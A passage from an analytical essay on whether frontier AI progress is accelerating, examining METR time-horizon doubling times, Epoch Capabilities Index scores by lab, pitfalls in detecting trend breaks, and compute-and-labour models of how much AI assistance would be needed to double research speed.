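| Quadratic | 2.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 16 | 22.5 | 30 | 38.5 | 70 |

With three years of data, the two curves are never more than 1.5 points apart at these dates, and they are still only 1.5 points apart six months after the data stop. Recent ECI scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so even a perfect six-month test could hardly distinguish the curves. Two years after the data stop, they differ by 12 points. Epoch's test is therefore good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but it can't show whether the frontier has settled at a faster pace or is still accelerating.

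### The doubling time of the time horizon

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold per year. In January 2026, METR replaced the original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The table compares the two versions' doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Start of the fit | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
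|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using the original estimates for the three oldest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, although the models hadn't changed. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, and on the new suite older models' horizons fell while newer models' rose. GPT-4's went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released those two models 877 days apart, so the original figures imply a 26-fold increase and a doubling time of about 188 days, while the revised figures imply a 61-fold increase and a doubling time of about 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

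In both versions, fits that start later give shorter doubling times. Acceleration would produce this pattern, but the later fits also use fewer models, so a few new ones can change the result considerably. Time Horizon 1.1 covered 14 models at its launch, 11 of which had set records, and METR says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's fit from 2024 onwards gave 109 days, even on the original tasks.

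In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published another update that put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with some that were more open-ended. The new figure falls within the January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, so it shows that fast growth continued on harder tasks, but not that growth sped up.

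### When the tasks become too easy

METR needed harder tasks because the best models were completing most of the old ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less. A 50% time horizon is easy to estimate when a model passes many short tasks and fails many long ones, but if it fails only a few, those failures largely determine the estimate.

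The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The extra tasks helped with the models of late 2025, lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But Claude Opus 4.6 arrived the following month with a wide interval, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed to the near-saturated suite. The interval's upper end, 66 hours, is more than three and a half doublings above its lower end, or almost 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

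Saturation also makes the results depend more on the statistician's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that restrains the values a fitted curve can take. Correcting it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the same rate.

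Estimates of doubling times have proved more robust than estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, and neither does a constant ratio between benchmarks and real work.

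Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Whether the units are equal

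On METR's chart, a doubling in task length from four minutes to eight counts as much as one from four hours to eight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two are equally hard for AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. The curve was nearly straight in most places but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person much longer is only slightly harder for an AI system. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

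Frontier models crossed most of that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024. Time Horizon 1.1 puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and on the original suite o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024. If Fithian is right, METR's chart exaggerates how much ability models gained in those two years compared with the years since, and the acceleration after 2024 is larger than it appears from the doubling times.

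Epoch treats equal steps on the ECI as equal gains in capability, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can't provide such a scale. It says scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, because a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Stretching the scale in the right place would straighten any bend in the trend.

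Rankings alone give some evidence about 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, ten weeks after its reasoning model o1, but GPT-4.5 scored lower on the ECI (137.6 against 142.7, with 90% intervals that don't overlap). Stretching the scale can't reverse that order, so the jump between the two types of model doesn't depend on equal units. The claim that progress was twice as fast afterwards requires equal units. The doubling appears on both the ECI and the time horizon, whose units have different origins, which gives the claim some support, but both measures draw heavily on the same kinds of task.

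### Tasks that a computer can check

Most of the tasks behind the three accelerating measures are in mathematics and programming. A program can check whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so these tasks are easy to score. Developers can use the same checks to reward successful attempts in reinforcement learning, which makes this the easiest kind of work to train models on. Epoch's researchers warn that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

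Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's guide *Epoch Capabilities Index* says this could cause the index to overestimate some models, and that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do it more aggressively. Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects others from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of developers choosing favourable results. If all developers had always tuned to benchmarks to the same extent, scores would be too high but their rate of increase might be about right. If the practice became more common over time, progress would look faster than it was.

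METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

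These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but measuring a rate of progress requires results from at least two dates. METR has a rough comparison for evaluation design. It rated models "clearly below the bar" and, a year later, rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is an improvement, but two verbal grades don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

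Records of real work inside companies offer another check. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam compared extrapolated and internal horizons for the same model at 80% success and found a 33-fold gap; for Google, the gap is 41-fold. For the best model on 1 September, extrapolating from ECI scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those larger ratios imply horizons on real work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

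Even the smaller ratios are very large, but they combine several differences. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index, at lengths where METR's own measurements were unreliable. An 80% standard is also sensitive to impossible requests. If no one can complete more than a fifth of employees' requests, no model will succeed on 80% of them. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. That is only four months at one company, but it is the right kind of comparison for judging pace because it follows the same sort of work over time.

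An index can miss a lot about how well models do real work. In November, Hong reported Epoch's grades for six models on its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. Epoch hasn't graded older models in the same way, so the results give little evidence of whether this kind of ability is improving faster or slower than the ECI.

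These gaps matter because people use the trend lines to support much broader claims. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR measured software tasks, and a doubling time of seven or four months for those tasks can't be applied to management, teaching or law without evidence that AI has improved at the same rate in those fields.

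### Whether the faster pace will last

Reinforcement learning may also have produced a temporary burst of progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about Time Horizon 1.1, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training makes up a sizable share of compute spending.

The argument depends on reinforcement learning starting with a small share of computing power. Suppose a lab uses 99 units of computing power to train a model to predict text, and one unit for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 units to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. If each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, the first requires only 9% more computing power in total, while the third requires raising the total more than fivefold. Progress would then slow unless spending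 grew much faster or researchers found a better method.

So far the trend lines don't show a clear slowdown. Fable 5 was on Epoch's line in June 2026, and METR's November update still found a doubling time of under four months. Later ECI scores may be slightly below the line, but the gap is too small to distinguish a slowdown from ordinary variation between releases. The predicted slowdown also might not appear until 2027. If recent gains have been easy ones, the trend would look as it does now until further gains became harder.

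## One lab's scores against its own past and its rivals

The industry frontier can advance steadily despite large changes at individual labs, because only one or two labs set the records at any given time. Epoch AI lists each model's developer in its September scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation for a single lab.

### Anthropic's pace on the public index

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on 29 February 2024, scores 126.51 on the ECI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, scores 146.93. Anthropic gained 20.4 points in those 578 days, or about 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5 came out 253 days later and scores 162.48, a gain of 15.6 points, or about 22 a year.

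Anthropic's later pace, 22 points a year, was about 1.7 times its own earlier pace. It was also 1.6 times the pace of the industry's reasoning models (14 points a year) and 3.7 times the older industry rate (6 points a year). Only the comparison with Anthropic's own past is evidence that the lab sped up, because a lab that had always gained 22 points a year would have the same ratios to the industry rates.

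The result depends heavily on which model comes last:

| Last model counted | Released | ECI | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Relative to Anthropic's earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.73 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.59 | 18.0 | 1.4 times |

As with the industry's frontier, Anthropic's pace looks faster if we stop measuring on the day of a record. Moving the end date twelve days later, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, raises the ratio from 1.3 to 1.7. Moving it another six weeks, to Opus 5, lowers the ratio to 1.4. Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5, so it wasn't a record for Anthropic, but counting only records makes little difference. If we hold Anthropic's best score at 162.48 until the data end on 13 August, the ratio is again 1.4.

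The scores are also uncertain. Varying Fable 5's score across its 90% interval changes the ratio from 1.4 to 2.1. The scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3 Opus have errors too, and a rough calculation that treats all three errors as independent gives a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.4. With Opus 5 as the last model, the range is about 1.0 (no change) to 1.9.

The reference period matters too, because Anthropic's earlier progress was uneven. Its scores rose 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then only 8.6 points a year until Sonnet 4.5. The pace up to Fable 5 is 1.5 times the first rate and 2.6 times the second.

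### One speed-up at each lab

In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning training arriving late. The argument depends on each lab having roughly doubled its pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Epoch's scores support a large change at OpenAI. OpenAI's best score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 129.1 in August 2024, or 2 points a year, and then rose 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to mid-August 2026. That is far more than a doubling, but the size of the change is uncertain because GPT-4's 90% interval is nine points wide, so the earlier rate could easily have been several points higher.

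OpenAI then sped up enough to pass its rivals, which made the industry's trend almost the same as its own. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models.

Anthropic's pace barely changed in 2024. Its scores rose 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3 Opus, and 12 a year from then until October 2024. According to nostalgebraist, the later doubling of pace is visible without any unreleased models. The public scores do show a faster pace, but by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 rather than 2.

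Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist doubts that agents are needed to explain a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab sped up, so if both doubled their pace, Anthropic would still be improving faster and could catch up.

### Had reasoning training really come late?

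Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch counts as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025, so Anthropic released one five months after OpenAI's o1-mini, not a year after. It scored 141.8, only 0.9 points below the record, which o1 held. It beat Anthropic's previous best by 7.5 points, and o1-mini had beaten OpenAI's previous best by 7.6.

OpenAI gained another 10.4 points in the seven months after o1-mini, while Anthropic gained 5.1 in the seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Late arrival can therefore explain Anthropic's break only if it means that Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning, from a small programme in early 2025 to a much larger one towards the end of the year. That fits nostalgebraist's wording, which refers to "large-scale" training. But outsiders can't check this explanation without knowing how much computing power Anthropic used for reinforcement learning.

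METR did see such figures. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic shared, which included measures of reinforcement learning and of training compute in each domain. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This rules out an increase in total compute as the cause, but a lab can also move compute from one kind of training to another without using more overall.

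METR replies more directly by tentatively attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it says other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist may therefore disagree more about what sustained Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 than about how it began.

The fast pace has continued since then. In December, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had reported an AECI score of 186.3 for an internal model, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. That gap is about the same as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that this was on trend, because another step at the same pace would have reached 185 by mid-November. This is evidence against a brief burst, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because nostalgebraist also expects a steady climb at the new rate. A slope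 that kept steepening would be better evidence that AI tools were feeding back into research.

OpenAI's scores offer another test, since its researchers also have strong AI tools. OpenAI gained about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and 13 a year from then until the data ended in mid-August. Its pace after GPT-5 Pro looks faster if the count stops at GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, when it had gained 21 points a year, nearly as fast as Anthropic up to Fable 5. That looks like a second speed-up, which the late-arrival argument doesn't predict, but it leaves out the months after April, when OpenAI set no new record.

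### Catching up without moving the frontier

A lab that starts behind can improve faster than the leader for years even if the frontier isn't speeding up. The table compares each lab's best ECI score on 29 September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out, with its best on 13 August 2026.

| Lab | Best in September 2025 | Best in August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 16.8 |
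| Anthropic | 146.9 | 162.5 | 15.6 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek | 145.0 | 155.2 | 10.2 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |

Meta improved fastest, gaining 22 points, but it started 17 points behind OpenAI and finished 7 points behind the leader. Its gain did not raise the industry's frontier, which rose by 12.5 points. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, also gained more than Anthropic but remained behind.

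Part of Anthropic's progress looks like catch-up. In February 2024 its best score was level with OpenAI's, at 126.5 against 126.2. By September 2025 it had fallen 3 points behind, and by August 2026 it was 0.8 points ahead, which is well within the error. Over the whole period Anthropic gained 36.0 points and OpenAI 35.5, though at different times.

But starting behind doesn't guarantee a fast gain. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the same score as Anthropic, 146.9, but it then gained 9.2 points while Anthropic gained 15.6. The 90% intervals for their best models in August 2026 don't overlap. Something besides distance from the leader made Anthropic faster than xAI, but the scores don't show what.

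Differences in how labs train for benchmarks can also distort these comparisons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs'. If rivals do tune more, some of their gains in the table come from that tuning rather than from greater ability.

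A lab's scores can also jump because it catches up with what it could have achieved earlier. In late November, METR analysed OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and found a sudden improvement around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that appeared around March, known as Spud, as bringing together the results of two years of research.

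Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply its backlog of ideas and spare computing power in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually think a lab's largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a further increase in scale. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". If it is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI-assisted research could keep the pace high.

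### Six months of progress in two

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own index, it was about six months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6. Todd adds that the two months become three if we count the further wait for a full release.

Outsiders estimated Mythos's score on the public index at about 161, close to Epoch's trend line for the industry, which was at about 159.5 in early April. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. But the two results aren't independent, because the outsiders had converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, as a commenter pointed out to Todd. Such conversions are shaky because, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, Anthropic's version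 draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, with few links to the public data.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. Each implies something different about Anthropic's later models:

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| A fluke, or a lab that had lagged catching up | Later models return to the old trend or move at the frontier's pace |
| An unusually large increase in training compute | The gain remains, but progress continues at the old rate or slower |
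| Models are learning general skills for long tasks | Progress on such tasks keeps speeding up, at other labs too |
| AI is making Anthropic's researchers far more productive | Progress keeps speeding up, first at labs with the best tools |

Todd favoured a fluke and an increase in compute as explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every two months, so this one would have brought forward a gain that would otherwise have come with later models.

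Todd thought AI assistance was too weak to explain the jump. Progress had to be three times as fast, but Anthropic estimated that making its staff four times as productive would less than double the pace. The staff who built Mythos also had to rely on earlier, weaker models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. Fable 5 was half a point above Epoch's trend line in June, and Opus 5 was two points below it in July. By that test, Anthropic had caught up with the industry's trend but had not moved clearly above it.

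Anthropic's index showed a different result by November. Mowshowitz concedes that its scores for public models could reflect a single jump at Mythos, such as a one-off increase in compute would produce, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The scores for unreleased models don't fit that explanation, because they keep rising at the faster pace. This is good evidence against a fluke, but it comes from the same index on which Anthropic looked fastest in the first place.

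### Searching until something bends

People began studying Anthropic's trend closely because it seemed to have changed pace, and that makes an ordinary statistical test misleading. Suppose an observer tracks five labs on ten metrics, none of which has really changed pace, and uses a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Across the 50 combinations, the observer should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. An observer who reports only the most striking result will seem to have strong evidence of a change in pace that never happened.

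Benchmark scores are correlated, so false breaks tend to occur together. A model that does unusually well on one programming test will probably do well on another, so one lucky release may cause three false breaks. The expected number is still 2.5, but more searches will produce no false breaks and more will produce several.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 5%. At the 38% rate of Ho and colleagues' method, the observer should expect 19 false breaks among the 50 combinations.

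Singling out the fastest lab exaggerates its speed, even without a formal test. Five labs might all gain exactly 14 points a year. If each score has a 90% interval of three points either way, and the errors are independent, the fastest-looking lab will appear to gain about 17. A report on that lab alone would describe a pace about 20% above the industry's, though the difference was only measurement error. Its next measured gain would probably be closer to 14, and people might wrongly conclude that it had slowed down.

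The analyst can also choose the date of the break. When Anthropic fitted two lines to its index in the spring, the second was 1.86 times as steep as the first with the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep with the break at Opus 4.6. Mythos has far more influence on the 4.28 figure because so few models follow that break. The choice of metric changes the estimates even for the industry's well-supported speed-up of 2024. Using METR's time horizon, Epoch AI dates that speed-up to October instead of April and puts the increase in pace at only 40%.

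Choosing which models to include has a similar effect. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index with only public models, with only Opus models, and with only the largest family available at each date. Each version is defensible. In Epoch's public scores, Opus models gained 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and 17.7 a year from then to Opus 5. The later rate is 1.4 times the earlier one, even without Fable 5 or any Sonnet model. dprkay also noticed that some unreleased models in METR's chart share dates with public ones, and infers that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent data points than dots.

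Anthropic's speed-up may still be real. An analyst can correct for a search by requiring stronger evidence. With 50 combinations, lowering the false-alarm rate for each from 5% to 0.1% keeps the chance of any false break at or below 5%. Testing on new data is better still. If a pattern is first noticed in models released up to June, the analyst can exclude those models and test it on later ones.

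### Choosing the comparison in advance

An analyst who wants to know whether a lab will speed up over the next year should write down the index, the start and end dates, and the rule for including models before the new scores arrive. Calendar dates are safer than release dates, because with release dates the measurement could end at an impressive launch. Unreleased models should count in both periods or in neither. Otherwise, the lab's pace may seem to rise only because outsiders have begun to see its work earlier.

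The explanation being tested should determine the date of a possible break. To test whether coding agents sped up research, an analyst can take the date when most of the lab's researchers began working with them and add a stated delay for the work to reach finished models. The analyst should then try the same date on other labs. When the data start in February 2024 and are split at September 2025, OpenAI's pace fell from 15 to 13 points a year and Google DeepMind's from 18 to 13, while Meta's doubled from 12 to 25. Anthropic's rise was therefore not part of a general speedup, but Meta's rise was larger, and Meta was rebuilding from far behind.

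The comparison group should depend on the question and on where labs stand at the start. To test whether Anthropic did more than catch up, it makes sense to compare it with labs that started at a similar distance from the frontier. A rule of "every lab within six points of the leader on 29 September 2025" selects OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their median gain by mid-August was 11.3 points, so Anthropic was 1.4 times as fast. Compared instead with Meta and Moonshot, whose average gain was 19.4 points, Anthropic was 20% slower. Nobody published the six-point rule in September 2025, so its result deserves less confidence than it would if the rule had been fixed beforehand.

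## What rate compute, spending and researchers would predict

An input-based baseline estimates how fast a lab should improve given its computing power and staff. It accounts for what each lab spent to get its scores, which a comparison of scores alone does not. If a lab improves faster than the estimate, the difference needs another explanation, such as help from AI tools.

### The growth formula

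If a lab trains this year's model with four times as much compute as last year's, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go three times as far, its effective compute grows 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two factors add:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

The pace is the sum. Doubling it means squaring the yearly factor, so 12-fold growth would become 144-fold.

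Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. They warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce. Not every release follows the trend; OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. How much compute that growth buys depends on prices. Todd says the price of compute used to fall about 30% a year, so four times the money would buy 5.7 times the compute. In early 2026 the price rose 30% in four months. If it rose 30% over a whole year, four times the money would buy only 3.1 times the compute.

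### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates of how far the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of pretraining (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Capability index, main method (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
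| Capability index, alternative fit (2025) | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Capability index, direct observation (2025) | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Anson Ho's own guess for all training (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The three estimates from 2025 come from Ho and colleagues. For the direct observation, they looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. This method can give a badly wrong annual rate when two releases are close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that reduction every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

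Statistical models avoid such absurd results by fitting one equation to compute, capability and time, but they need stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated. None of the methods fully captures progress in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, because labs publish little about the compute they use for it.

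"Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. That is a large gain for a lab that is catching up, but someone had to train the larger model first, so the gain is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can advance.

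### A prediction in index points

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to convert effective compute into scores. In Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more points on the ECI. If better algorithms are worth as much as the compute they save, then annual growth of 4.5 times in training compute and three times in algorithmic efficiency predicts a gain of about 17 points a year.

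The industry's frontier has risen by 14 to 15.5 points a year since 2024, roughly the predicted rate. But the prediction falls to 14 points with an algorithmic estimate of twofold a year and rises to 25 with an estimate of tenfold, so Anthropic's earlier pace of 13 points a year and its later pace of 22 are both close to some defensible prediction. The conversion is also uncertain because newer models tend to use more compute, so a simple comparison across models may credit compute with gains from better algorithms.

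The formula is more useful for judging a change in pace. If a lab's inputs keep growing at the old rate while its models improve twice as fast, we can calculate how much the rest of the process must have sped up.

### What a doubled pace requires

Let *s* be the share of normal growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms, so training compute supplies 1 − *s*. If algorithms improve *x* times as fast as before and training compute keeps its old growth rate, the new pace, relative to the old one, is

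(1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*

Setting this equal to 2 gives *x* = 1 + 1/*s*. Algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if they supplied half of normal growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds.

With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale (*s* = 42%). To double the pace of progress, effective compute would have to grow 182-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 3.4 times as fast on a log scale. Under Ho's guess that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, *s* is 60% and the required speed-up is about 2.7 times.

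The derivation assumes that training compute kept its old growth rate, which is consistent with METR's finding on Anthropic's compute, as Lorica reports it.

### From better algorithms to faster researchers

Cotra's equal weighting of labour and experiment compute comes from a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

research output = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates the required algorithmic speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large Anthropic's speed-up is and how much AI contributed to it. Squaring this wider range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

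A ninefold uplift would speed up research more than having nine times as many employees, because the extra employees would duplicate one another's work and need managing. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to research output. Keeping that assumption but changing the weight on labour produces very different answers:

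| Weight on labour | Uplift to improve algorithms 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| One half | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 4 | 5.2 |

Costs can help estimate the right weight, because in this kind of model a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget equal to its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which points to the top row. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, adding labour would not speed up algorithmic progress.

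### Ideas get harder to find

A lab can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, so later gains tend to take more work. Economists write this as

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × effort^λ ÷ efficiency^β

where a positive β means that progress gets harder as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. To keep the rate constant, a lab must keep increasing its effort.

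Cunningham and colleagues estimate that lab staff grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. To estimate the growth of total effort, they weight each input's growth by its share of spending. If staff grows 2.5-fold and gets a third of the weight, and chips grow 3.3-fold and get two thirds, total effort grows about threefold a year, which matches the figure they use.

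Suppose AI tools tripled a lab's research effort overnight and the multiplier then stayed at three, while staff and chips kept growing as before. With λ and β both equal to 1, the rate of algorithmic progress would triple at first. It would fall to about 1.6 times the old rate after six months and about 1.3 times after a year, because the lab would have used up the easier ideas sooner.

Cotra therefore argues that the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. She guesses it is now about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. On the assumptions above, a lab would need a tenfold uplift after running algorithmic progress at twice the old rate for five months. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress at 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, and keeping that up for six months would take an uplift of 32 to 81, which is hard to believe. If Anthropic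 did keep up a doubled pace for that long, ideas probably run out more slowly than this model assumes, or some of the speed-up came from something other than extra labour.

### Running the model forward

In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's equal weights give 1.13 to 1.18 for the same gain. The result reaches Todd's figure if labour's weight is raised from 50% to 56% and algorithms account for two thirds of normal growth.

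Todd also gave a reason to expect a modest uplift. Claude Opus 4.6 could do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability and 14-hour tasks with 50% reliability, and Todd thought this would let researchers automate less than half their work. If the other half takes as long as before, automating half the work can at most double their output.

From those figures, Todd concluded that AI help was noticeable but too weak for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an ever faster rate. In the AI Futures Project's default model, such a takeoff was still about two years away. With a tenfold uplift, algorithms would instead improve 3.2 times as fast, and overall progress would be 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, before ideas became harder to find.

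### Progress at a fixed cost

The growth formula includes the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. A reasoning model can often score higher by working longer on each question, so some progress on benchmarks comes from using more compute per answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how much. They calculated the cost of running each model on each benchmark by multiplying archived prices from the model-comparison site Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, by the amount of text that models read and wrote in Epoch AI's tests. Their largest sample, for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. The sample for SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, had only 21 prices for 19 models.

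They first asked how quickly the price of a given score was falling, using the regression

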